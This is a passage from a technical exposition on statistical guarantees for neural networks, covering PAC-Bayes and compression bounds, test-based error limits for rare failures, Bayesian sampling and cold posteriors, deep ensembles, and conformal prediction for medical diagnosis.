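The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights drawn from Q. It measures how far the developer had to move from P to fit the data. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the formula is only 9.2, so the amount the bound adds to the training error depends mainly on the divergence. A divergence of 5,000 adds 20 percentage points, and one of 200,000 adds 129, which makes the bound vacuous.

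A weight that can vary without harming accuracy adds little to the bound. Suppose P gives a weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If fitting the data requires a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight adds 1.9 to the KL divergence from P. If a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9 are enough, it adds 0.015. A million weights of the first kind would make the bound vacuous, but a million of the second kind would add only about 36 percentage points.

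Dziugaite and Roy used this to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They centred P on the random starting weights and Q on the trained ones, then used gradient descent to adjust the mean and variance of every weight so as to minimise the bound itself. Three of their seven experiments show the pattern:

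| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error, trained network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error, weights drawn from Q | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Bound | 16.1% | 22.3% | Vacuous |

The bounds hold with probability 96.5 per cent. They use a tighter version of the inequality, since the simple formula would give about 24 per cent for the first network. Each weight in that network added only 0.011 on average to the bound's complexity term, so most weights could vary a good deal. Unlike the classical bounds, these also distinguish real learning from memorised noise. But for the same kind of network, held-out data gave an upper limit on the error rate of about 3 per cent, a fifth of the limit the theory could prove.

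### From digits to language models

Another way to keep the complexity penalty low is to compress the network. If a developer can store it in a file of b bits, a suitable P gives it a probability of roughly 2^−b, and the penalty is about 0.69b. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this to large image classifiers and obtained a limit of 96.5 per cent on the error rate. The paper calls its bounds far from tight, but considers what better compression would achieve. If a network with 10 per cent training error and 30 per cent test error could be compressed to 30 kibibytes, the simple formula would give a limit of about 36 per cent with ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

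Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They let training move the weights only along a limited number of random directions, so that a short list of numbers describes the whole network. They then rounded those numbers to a few levels and gave the commonest levels the shortest codes. Their bounds on the error rate, in per cent, depended heavily on how they chose P:

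| Dataset | P fixed before seeing any data | P trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The right-hand column is permissible because the bound uses only the examples that did not shape P. But Lotfi and colleagues found that testing the network at the centre of P on those remaining examples gave limits at least as good as earlier data-dependent bounds. Ordinary held-out testing therefore explains much of why the figures in that column are low. The left-hand column better measures what theory contributes, and its limit of 93.5 per cent for ImageNet is too high to help anyone decide whether to use a classifier.

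Even the left-hand column may depend less on learning theory than it appears to. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, split the compression bounds into the training error of the compressed network and a divergence term. Much of each bound came from the training error, which is large because compression damages the network. The divergence stayed almost flat as the amount of data grew, on both digits and CIFAR-10. They conclude that such a bound arguably reflects how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalises.

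*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes meaningful bounds for large language models as notoriously difficult to derive. It considers a smaller problem, in which the model stays fixed and the developer chooses only the prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows 50,000^50 prompts of 50 tokens, and the counting bound for a prompt chosen with 200 examples is above 100 per cent. The paper therefore uses a more informative P. If P gave each token of the chosen prompt a probability of one in twenty, the bound would still be about 62 percentage points above the measured error rate.

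*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's average loss per token using the number of active features in a learned dictionary instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, the upper bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing over the vocabulary. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens out of 50,257, while the measured loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to choosing among 165. The bound for Gemma-2B is somewhat better, at 13.60 bits compared with 17.97 for guessing. The GPT-2 bound is vacuous with 32,000 calibration tokens instead of 200,000.

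In July 2026, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* extended compression bounds to models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. It compresses the change that this training makes to the weights rather than the whole model. This sensibly reduces how much must be compressed, but the bound's complexity penalty then covers only the last stage of training.

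### What a PAC-Bayes bound certifies

The 16.1 per cent error bound that Dziugaite and Roy proved applies to a network that draws new weights from the distribution Q for every input, not to the trained network that a developer would normally install. The bound also limits the error of a majority vote over networks drawn from Q, which is closer to a Bayesian prediction. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the networks, as weighted by Q, must be wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the original bound, or 32.2 per cent.

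Compression bounds can bound the error of a single network with fixed weights, but only the compressed network, which may make more errors than the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) claims to bound the error of trained networks without compressing or otherwise modifying them.

All these bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. A bound for a pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai would not cover the network's use in Indiana. The bound would also apply only to the average error, as a test result does.

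The guarantee is frequentist because δ refers to repeated draws of the training set. P need not represent anyone's beliefs or give any probability to the correct function. It only has to be independent of the data, and a poor choice loosens the bound without making it false. Q need not be the Bayesian posterior, and Dziugaite and Roy chose Q by minimising the bound.

There is still a connection with Bayes' rule, because the posterior solves the optimisation problem that Melev and Kauermann described. With cross-entropy as the loss and P as the prior, the posterior is the Q that minimises n times the average training loss plus the divergence from P. It is a natural choice for Q, so long as its guarantee is understood to come from the theorem rather than from its being a posterior.

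### Is generalisation still a mystery?

Some researchers think that existing theory explains more than critics usually acknowledge. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that a learner can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise, as long as it prefers simple solutions among those that fit. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that increases with the power of x. This polynomial uses its low powers to fit data that follow a straight line, and generalises well, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly by using the high powers as well. Because a polynomial behaves in the same way as the networks in the random-label experiments, those experiments don't require a new theory of learning.

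Wilson, who helped derive the compression bounds, thinks that neural networks have a similar preference. After training, large networks can often be compressed to smaller files than small ones can, which would explain why adding weights need not lead to overfitting. The preference does not have to come from gradient descent. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with a low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised competitively.

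He counts the bounds as formal support, and calls 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 surprisingly tight. But that figure is for a P already trained on part of the data, and without this training the bound is 58.2 per cent. Zhang and Louis's criticism also bears on his argument, because a penalty that hardly changes between digits and photographs cannot explain why photographs are harder. They found that a different bound did follow the difficulty of the data. It uses a Bayesian quantity, the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. But they had to estimate this probability with a Gaussian process, so it cannot reflect how a particular network was trained.

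Wilson accepts that nobody yet knows precisely why larger networks prefer simpler solutions, or why networks learn useful features so efficiently. His reply to the Bayesian complaint is more secure. He reports that Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks also fit random labels and still generalise on real ones, so the behaviour that seemed puzzling does not result from keeping a single set of weights.

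### Testing a finished network

An error bound from a held-out test needs no penalty for the network's flexibility. The developer fixes the network before using the test examples, so P and Q are the same and the divergence is zero. With the 10,000 test digits in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the upper limit on the true error rate was only about half a percentage point above the observed rate. This method works for a network of any size and does not require knowing why the network generalises.

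The limit is especially simple when a test finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a network makes no errors on n test scans, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so a network that makes no errors on 1,000 scans probably errs on fewer than 0.3 per cent of such scans. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n. To support a claim of one error in a million, the developer would need about three million correctly labelled scans and no errors.

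The trials must also be independent. Thirty frames from one second of driving show nearly the same scene, so they do not count as thirty trials. The limit also applies only to the population tested. If the test includes six scans of children and the network gets all six right, the exact calculation rules out only error rates above 39 per cent for children.

Using the same test set repeatedly weakens the guarantee. For one network and 10,000 examples, a simple bound puts the true error at most 1.2 points above the observed error. If a developer tests 1,000 networks and keeps the best, the margin has to be 2.2 points. The increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the developer designed all the networks before seeing any scores. Suppose instead that 1,000 networks guess at random on a test with two classes. The developer reverses the answers of those that scored below half, then combines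 all 1,000 by majority vote. The vote will score about 60 per cent on this test but only 50 per cent on new data.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether years of reuse had made the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets unreliable. They collected new test images by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the networks kept almost the same ranking, and improvements on the old test were, if anything, larger on the new one. If reuse had caused the fall, the newest networks should have lost their advantage. Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder, and in 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the fall on ImageNet to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected.

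Reuse therefore seems to have done little harm on these benchmarks. For safety, the size of the drop in accuracy matters more than its cause. A careful attempt to repeat the data collection changed the measured error rate by more than ten percentage points, about ten times the margin that the bound for a single network allows for chance.

### When the acceptable rate is very low

Serious accidents are rare enough to make testing impractical. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made their calculation in 2016. If each mile counts as a trial, a self-driving system must drive

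3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death before anyone can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive far enough to have about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

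Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in the same calculation, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. Driving records can therefore show much sooner whether a system injures people too often than whether it kills them too often. But the calculation assumes the system stays the same. If the developer retrains the network after 200 million miles, the old miles are evidence about the new version only if retraining made nothing worse.

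Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is about one per billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still need 34 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish such rates for software.

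Redundancy could reduce the testing needed, but this argument depends on the systems failing independently. Two systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would then fail together only about once in a billion hours. Testing one system to the 32,000-hour level would take about 95,000 hours, which is feasible. But confirming independence would itself take a vast amount of testing. Independence is also implausible for networks trained on the same data, given that severe pixelation lowered the accuracy of all 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' networks by a similar amount.

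Bayesian statistics does not avoid the problem. Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered someone who starts with no real knowledge of the failure rate and watches a system run for t hours without a failure. With a flat prior on the rate, the 95 per cent upper limit is again 3/t, and the chance that the system will survive another t hours is only one half. A year of testing could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours only if the prior very strongly favoured such a low rate. An engineer might use physics and long experience to justify that prior for a simple mechanical part, but a prior over network weights has no comparable basis.

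## Does averaging over many sets of weights do better, and at what cost?

Under log loss or the Brier score, an averaged prediction scores at least as well as the individual networks do on average. The two sets of weights that gave a scan tumour probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 have an average prediction of 0.75. If the patient has a tumour, their log losses are 0.05 and 0.60, which average 0.32, while the averaged prediction's loss is 0.29. If the patient has no tumour, the two losses average 1.90 and the averaged prediction's loss is 1.39. The improvement comes from the logarithm's curvature, so it holds for any collection of networks, Bayesian or not.

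The averaged prediction can be worse than that of the best network in the collection, and it takes more compute than using a single network. A developer with enough compute to train ten networks could train one larger network instead. A Bayesian also has to show that a closer approximation to the posterior predicts better than any collection of networks that needs little compute.

### What makes the posterior hard to compute

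The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), is a sum over every possible set of weights. Trying just ten values for each of a million weights would require summing over 10^1,000,000 combinations. Sampling methods avoid this sum because they only compare the plausibility of one set of weights with another, and p(D) cancels in the ratio. But they still have to find the plausible regions, which are scattered.

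Many of the posterior's peaks are copies of one another. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so a layer of 16 units has 16!, or about 21 trillion, equivalent arrangements. These copies add nothing to the average, but they make it hard to tell whether a sampler has explored enough. Other peaks correspond to networks that make different predictions on new inputs, and an approximation that misses these peaks loses the intended benefit of averaging.

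The Laplace approximation is among the least computationally demanding methods. Papamarkou and colleagues estimate that it adds only a few more passes through the training data. It covers only the region around one peak of the posterior. The posterior there is often not bell-shaped, so the approximation can include weights that fit badly and make predictions underconfident. Variational inference usually settles on one peak too. When it uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, it also doubles the storage and ignores how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another.

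A deep ensemble reaches several peaks of the posterior but takes only one point from each, and it averages its members' predictions equally, however probable each member's weights are. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that takes little compute, adds random noise to gradient descent so that the weights keep moving after they fit the data. Its samples are biased because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples and does not check its moves against the exact posterior.

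### What near-exact sampling found

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball in a landscape whose valleys are the most plausible settings. The algorithm pushes the ball in a random direction, simulates its path for a fixed time and takes the end point as the next sample. Simulating the path in short steps introduces small errors. The algorithm corrects for them by rejecting some moves, so that in the long run the samples follow the exact posterior.

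Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used this method to study the posterior and did not recommend it for practical use. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed the gradient over the whole training set. One sample therefore took about 140 times as much computation as ordinary training, which took 500 passes through the data. Longer steps would have reduced the computation, but in a trial, steps five times as long lowered the average acceptance rate from 72 to 46 per cent. On 512 of Google's specialised processors, a sample took about an hour. At that rate, three chains of 290 samples each, run in parallel, take twelve days.

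They compared the result with methods that need less computation, using the same architecture and data. The table gives accuracy and agreement in per cent. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, it is the agreement between one chain and the other two. The computation figures for the two sampling methods are for one chain.

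| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 500 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 800 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 25,000 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 10,000 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 20 million |

Averaging clearly helped on ordinary images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was six percentage points more accurate than a single network and about one point more accurate than the ensemble, and had the best log loss. But Langevin dynamics matched it to within the variation between runs, using about a two-thousandth of the computation. On corrupted images, every form of averaging that used less computation beat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's near-exact posterior, whose idle weights are set at random and react to the corruption.

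Methods closer to the posterior were not steadily better calibrated either. The single network was very overconfident, and all the averaging methods were somewhat underconfident. The ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated. In detecting unfamiliar images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on house numbers, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector based on distances between features scored 0.882 and 0.991.

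Averaging overconfident networks can produce well-calibrated predictions. For some test images, the chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the true class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0. Each network was extremely confident, but if seven in ten favoured the true class, the average would be about 0.7.

The single network in this comparison was weaker than one a developer would normally train. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation, the usual practice of also training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, because it does not fit neatly into Bayes' rule. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced residual networks, reported 91.25 per cent accuracy for a single 20-layer network trained with augmentation. The two networks differ in other details, and the 2021 study used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images. Still,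 augmentation seems to have made one network at least as accurate as the posterior average, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### Why a colder posterior predicted better

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the posterior predicted worse than a single ordinary network. It improved a great deal when they sharpened it with a temperature T below 1:

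p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1 it counts every training example, and the prior, ten times over. For a Gaussian posterior, the spread of the weights shrinks to √0.1, or 32 per cent, of its former width. As T approaches zero, only the highest peak remains, which is the point estimate that ordinary training with weight decay looks for. (This temperature acts on the distribution over weights and is different from the one that rescales a finished network's scores.)

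The result became known as the cold posterior effect. It called the Bayesian programme into question, because there is little reason to approximate the exact posterior more closely if it predicts badly. Izmailov and colleagues reran the image experiment with Wenzel's code and found that the effect disappeared when they turned data augmentation off. Ten altered copies of one photograph give a network more information than the original alone, but less than ten new photographs would. The standard likelihood does not account for this, and lowering the temperature may partly correct the problem.

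Wenzel and colleagues also reported the cold posterior effect on film reviews, where augmentation is a less obvious explanation because mirrored and shifted copies are a technique for images. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the reviews, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of any temperature they tried. An inaccurate sampler may have caused the earlier result.

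Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, found a further cause in the classification likelihood, which can greatly overstate how noisy the labels are. Suppose that before seeing a label, one considers every combination of probabilities for 100 classes equally plausible. After one label, the expected probability of that class is

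(1 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 2%

CIFAR-100's labels are mostly right, so they don't warrant such caution, which would suit nearly random labels. At a temperature of 0.01, the label counts 100 times, which raises the expected probability of the observed class to 101/200, or about 50 per cent. The paper also offers a solution that leaves the temperature at 1 and changes the model of the labels so that the unobserved classes start with much less weight. If each class starts with a weight of 0.01 instead of 1, the expected probability is 1.01/2, again about 50 per cent. A real network links the predictions for different images, so this arithmetic only illustrates the problem.

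In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) had similarly argued that common priors overestimate label noise in clean academic datasets. For such datasets, cooling can express the reasonable belief that labelling the same images again would teach us little. That belief would be wrong for skin lesions on which three in ten dermatologists disagree with the majority. A developer therefore has to specify how noisy the labels are or choose the temperature on held-out data.

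### When the model is wrong

Label noise is one case of misspecification, in which the assumptions behind the likelihood or the prior do not match the process that produced the data. Bayes' rule gives the correct update if those assumptions hold, but otherwise more data can concentrate the posterior on a wrong answer.

Suppose a driving dataset contains 30 nearly identical frames from one second of video, and one such frame favours weights A over weights B by odds of 2 to 1. The 30 frames together provide hardly more evidence than one. But a likelihood that treats them as independent multiplies the odds from each frame together, giving 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one. B then contributes almost nothing to the average, although the data only slightly favour A. Correcting this posterior would take a temperature above 1, whereas the correction for clean labels is a temperature below 1.

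Papamarkou and colleagues argue that averaging over model structures as well as weights softens the effect of misspecification. It can do so when the models make different errors and each keeps a substantial share of the posterior. With a lot of data, however, one model usually takes nearly all of it. If two architectures are both wrong but one has a log loss 0.01 lower per example, then after 10,000 examples the odds in its favour are e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ to 1. An ensemble that kept both with equal votes might predict better, but Bayes' rule concentrates the posterior on the single best model on the list rather than the best mixture.

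Melev and Kauermann regard the posterior as only a weighted ensemble of models. They cite the cold posterior effect, in which counting the evidence more than once improves predictions, as evidence against the standard view. Such an improvement would mean that Bayes' rule was not making the best use of the evidence. They say the repeated counting can be justified if the class of models is misspecified.

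Their concern that the prior dominates when weights outnumber examples only partly fits the results of Izmailov and colleagues. For most weights, the posterior was about as wide as the prior, so the data did little to narrow down those weights individually. Yet three differently shaped priors gave almost the same accuracy on film reviews, between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent, and a wide range of prior widths beat ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the architecture influences the network's functions more than the details of the prior do. But all these priors were vague and centred on zero, so the experiment did not test a confident prior that was wrong.

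No choice of prior or temperature can supply missing data, such as scans of children when every training scan comes from an adult.

### One larger network instead

Deep ensembles are the usual compromise between a single network and sampling, but their advantage over one network depends on that network's size. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. This version of the score sums the squared errors over all classes, and lower is better. The two approaches also tended to improve predictions on the same images. Their improvements over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

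They then asked whether disagreement within an ensemble warns of changed conditions. Define a prediction's uncertainty as 1 − Σ p_k². The uncertainty of an ensemble then splits exactly into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

In the tumour example, the members have uncertainties of 0.095 and 0.495, which average 0.295. The averaged prediction of 0.75 has an uncertainty of 0.375, so the members' disagreement contributes the remaining 0.08. The averaged prediction's Brier score is also better than the members' average score by exactly 0.08, whether or not the patient has a tumour.

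Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on photographs from a new source, but only as much as the rise in the members' own uncertainty predicted. When that uncertainty was the same, there was almost no extra disagreement on the new photographs, so disagreement gave little separate warning. They therefore advise against treating disagreement as a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty. They also note that exact Bayesian inference does give this extra disagreement, so the criticism applies to ensembles as a substitute for the posterior and not to the posterior itself.

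Finally, they compared performance on familiar and changed images for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Among single networks, performance on changed images rose predictably with performance on familiar ones. Ensembles followed the same trend on accuracy, log loss and the Brier score, so an ensemble was more robust than its members only to the extent that it did better on familiar images.

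Abe and colleagues claim only that a suitably chosen larger network can match an ensemble. This need not conflict with the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, in which doubling the filters of a single network did not match the ensemble's calibration under heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues concede that such a larger network is not always easy to train, and call ensembles a reliable way to improve performance. All their test images belonged to classes the networks had been trained on, so the results do not show whether disagreement within an ensemble helps to detect unknown classes.

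The comparison also depends on the memory budget. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) compared one wide network with several thinner ones that used the same total memory. It found that splitting one network into several independent ones improved performance once the budget was large enough. A developer with little memory may therefore do better with a single network.

### The claim that sampling is now affordable

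Papamarkou and colleagues argued in 2024 that Bayesian deep learning makes better use of small datasets, lets designers build in expert knowledge, and allows a system to defer to a person when it is uncertain. To show why it is needed, they cited two chatbots that wrongly accepted "osmium tetroxide" as the name for the formula of sulphuric acid, one with 100 per cent confidence and the other with 90. The example illustrates overconfidence but includes no Bayesian model that did better.

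They also acknowledged that it was still an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method could outperform deep ensembles. They wrote that if measuring uncertainty costs more than training a point-estimate network, it might be more prudent to spend the money on better predictions.

David Rügamer, one of the 25 signatories, has since taken a more optimistic position. In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Their method trains several networks in the usual way, as for an ensemble, and then starts a sampling chain from each. In one example, predicting the noise of an aerofoil, a single chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. The network had only three hidden layers of 16 units.

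For larger networks, they collected results from three other studies, one of them from Sommer's own group. In the table below, "averaged weights" means a single network whose weights are averaged over several points late in training. Lower log loss and calibration error are better.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log loss | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
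| | | Accuracy | 90% (ensemble) | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log loss | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 77% (ensemble) | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log loss | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, language | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC, unfamiliar inputs | 0.80 (one network) | 0.95 |
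| | | Loss on English text | 4.20 (one network) | 4.40 |

Sampling improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. The transformer's accuracy on Imagenette stayed at 77 per cent, which is low for a set of ten ImageNet classes chosen for being easy to tell apart, but its typical probability for the right class (the geometric mean) rose from 0.37 to 0.46. In the language model, sampling made unfamiliar inputs much easier to detect but made predictions of ordinary English slightly worse. Sommer and Rügamer overlook this slight decline when they describe the evidence as consistent parity or superiority.

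The claim of equal cost also applies only to training. Suppose a developer uses ten chains of 100 samples each for the 11.2-million-weight network, storing each weight in four bytes. By their estimate of the time for sampling, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Training, relative to one network | Storage | Networks run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 45 megabytes | 1 |
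| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 450 megabytes | 10 |
| Ten chains of 100 samples | About 20 | 45 gigabytes | 1,000 |

Disk space is cheap, but running every network may take too long. If one network takes 10 milliseconds to process a camera image, a thousand in sequence take ten seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres. Running the networks in parallel shortens the delay but needs more hardware. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network, and they call for research on condensing the samples into a smaller set. They also accept that nobody can guarantee that a chain has converged on the posterior of a large network.

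In their table, the largest network for which sampling competes with a deep ensemble has 22 million weights. Ovadia and colleagues used a network of similar size, about 25 million weights, in the ImageNet tests where the ensemble was the best calibrated on corrupted images. The comparison on a 73-million-weight network did not include an ensemble, and the Llama experiment sampled under 3 per cent of the model and compared it with one ordinary network. Sommer and Rügamer think it is still unclear how much epistemic uncertainty benefits language models that write freely. They expect it to help more when a model chooses among fixed answers, as in medical triage, and suggest sampling only a small part of the weights.

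## What guarantees can frequentist statistics itself add to a trained network?

A hospital that has a trained network and 999 labelled scans from outside the training set can add a frequentist guarantee to the network's answers without retraining it. The method, split conformal prediction, replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. The set contains the right one with a probability the hospital chooses in advance. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, because it depends only on an assumption about the data.

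### From scores to sets

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure for a classifier. With 999 calibration scans and a target of 90 per cent coverage, it has three steps:

1. Run the network on each calibration scan and subtract the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis from one. The result is the scan's score, which is high when the network is badly wrong.
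2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the threshold.
3. For a new scan, score every possible diagnosis as if it were the correct one, and output all those with scores no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a set of two diagnoses, and 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 give a set of one. For n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.

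The proof needs exchangeability, which means that the 999 calibration scans and the new scan were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new scan's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent. (Tied scores can only raise the coverage.)

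This proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, so coverage alone does not show that a network is good. A program that ignores the scan, lists every diagnosis nine times out of ten and lists none the tenth time also has 90 per cent coverage. A better network gives smaller sets, but the theorem does not guarantee small sets. Huang notes that the sets tend to be uninformative when the underlying model is poor. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested three conformal methods on three networks and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

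Strict coverage targets require many calibration scans. With eight scans and a 90 per cent target, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so it is set to infinity and every prediction set contains every diagnosis. A finite threshold requires at least nine scans for 90 per cent coverage, 999 for 99.9 per cent, and 999,999 for one miss in a million.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration examples, the coverage from any one set is typically between 88 and 92 per cent. With 99 examples, the spread is about three times as wide. A small shortfall therefore does not necessarily indicate a fault. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2, 89.7 and 79.7 per cent for targets of 95, 90 and 80.

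For a network that predicts a quantity, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the true value. The output is then an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of the prediction. *Degrees of uncertainty* used conformal intervals with a deep network that estimates core body temperature. With a target of 90 per cent, the intervals contained the true value 94.75 per cent of the time, compared with 14.78 per cent for an existing method.

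Coverage counts all misses equally, but a related method, conformal risk control, can limit a chosen kind of error. For example, if a network marks the pixels of a tumour, the developer can lower the marking threshold until the average share of tumour pixels missed on 1,000 calibration images is at most 9.91 per cent. The expected share missed on a new image is then at most 10 per cent.

### Ninety per cent of which patients?

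Statisticians call coverage averaged over all patients marginal coverage. A patient would rather have conditional coverage, a 90 per cent chance of a correct set for people with exactly the same measurements. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the difference with two groups that make up 90 and 10 per cent of the population. If the sets are always right for the first group and always wrong for the second, marginal coverage is still 90 per cent.

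In practice, differences in coverage between groups are usually smaller. In a test on chest X-rays, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* measured 90.0 per cent coverage overall, but 84.2 per cent for one of the two classes and 92.0 per cent for the other. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that coverage in hospital records was also on target overall but lower in several clinically important subgroups.

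A hospital can fix this for groups it has thought of by calibrating each group separately, so that the threshold for children comes only from children's scans. When the groups are diagnoses, it calculates a threshold for each one and includes every diagnosis whose score is below its threshold. Each group then needs enough calibration scans of its own.

This guarantee cannot be extended to individual patients without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets out the known result for predicted quantities. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, and patients' measurements vary continuously, its intervals have infinite expected length for almost every patient. This is because no two patients have exactly the same measurements, so the data cannot rule out an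 abrupt change in outcomes at a given patient's exact values.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95 per cent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5 per cent marginal coverage. Even if the 0.5 per cent of patients whose intervals miss all belong to a single tenth of the population, that group's miss rate is only 5 per cent. But the intervals become very wide, and they proved that no method can do much better. Useful guarantees are possible only for a restricted collection of groups, such as groups of patients who are similar by some chosen measure.

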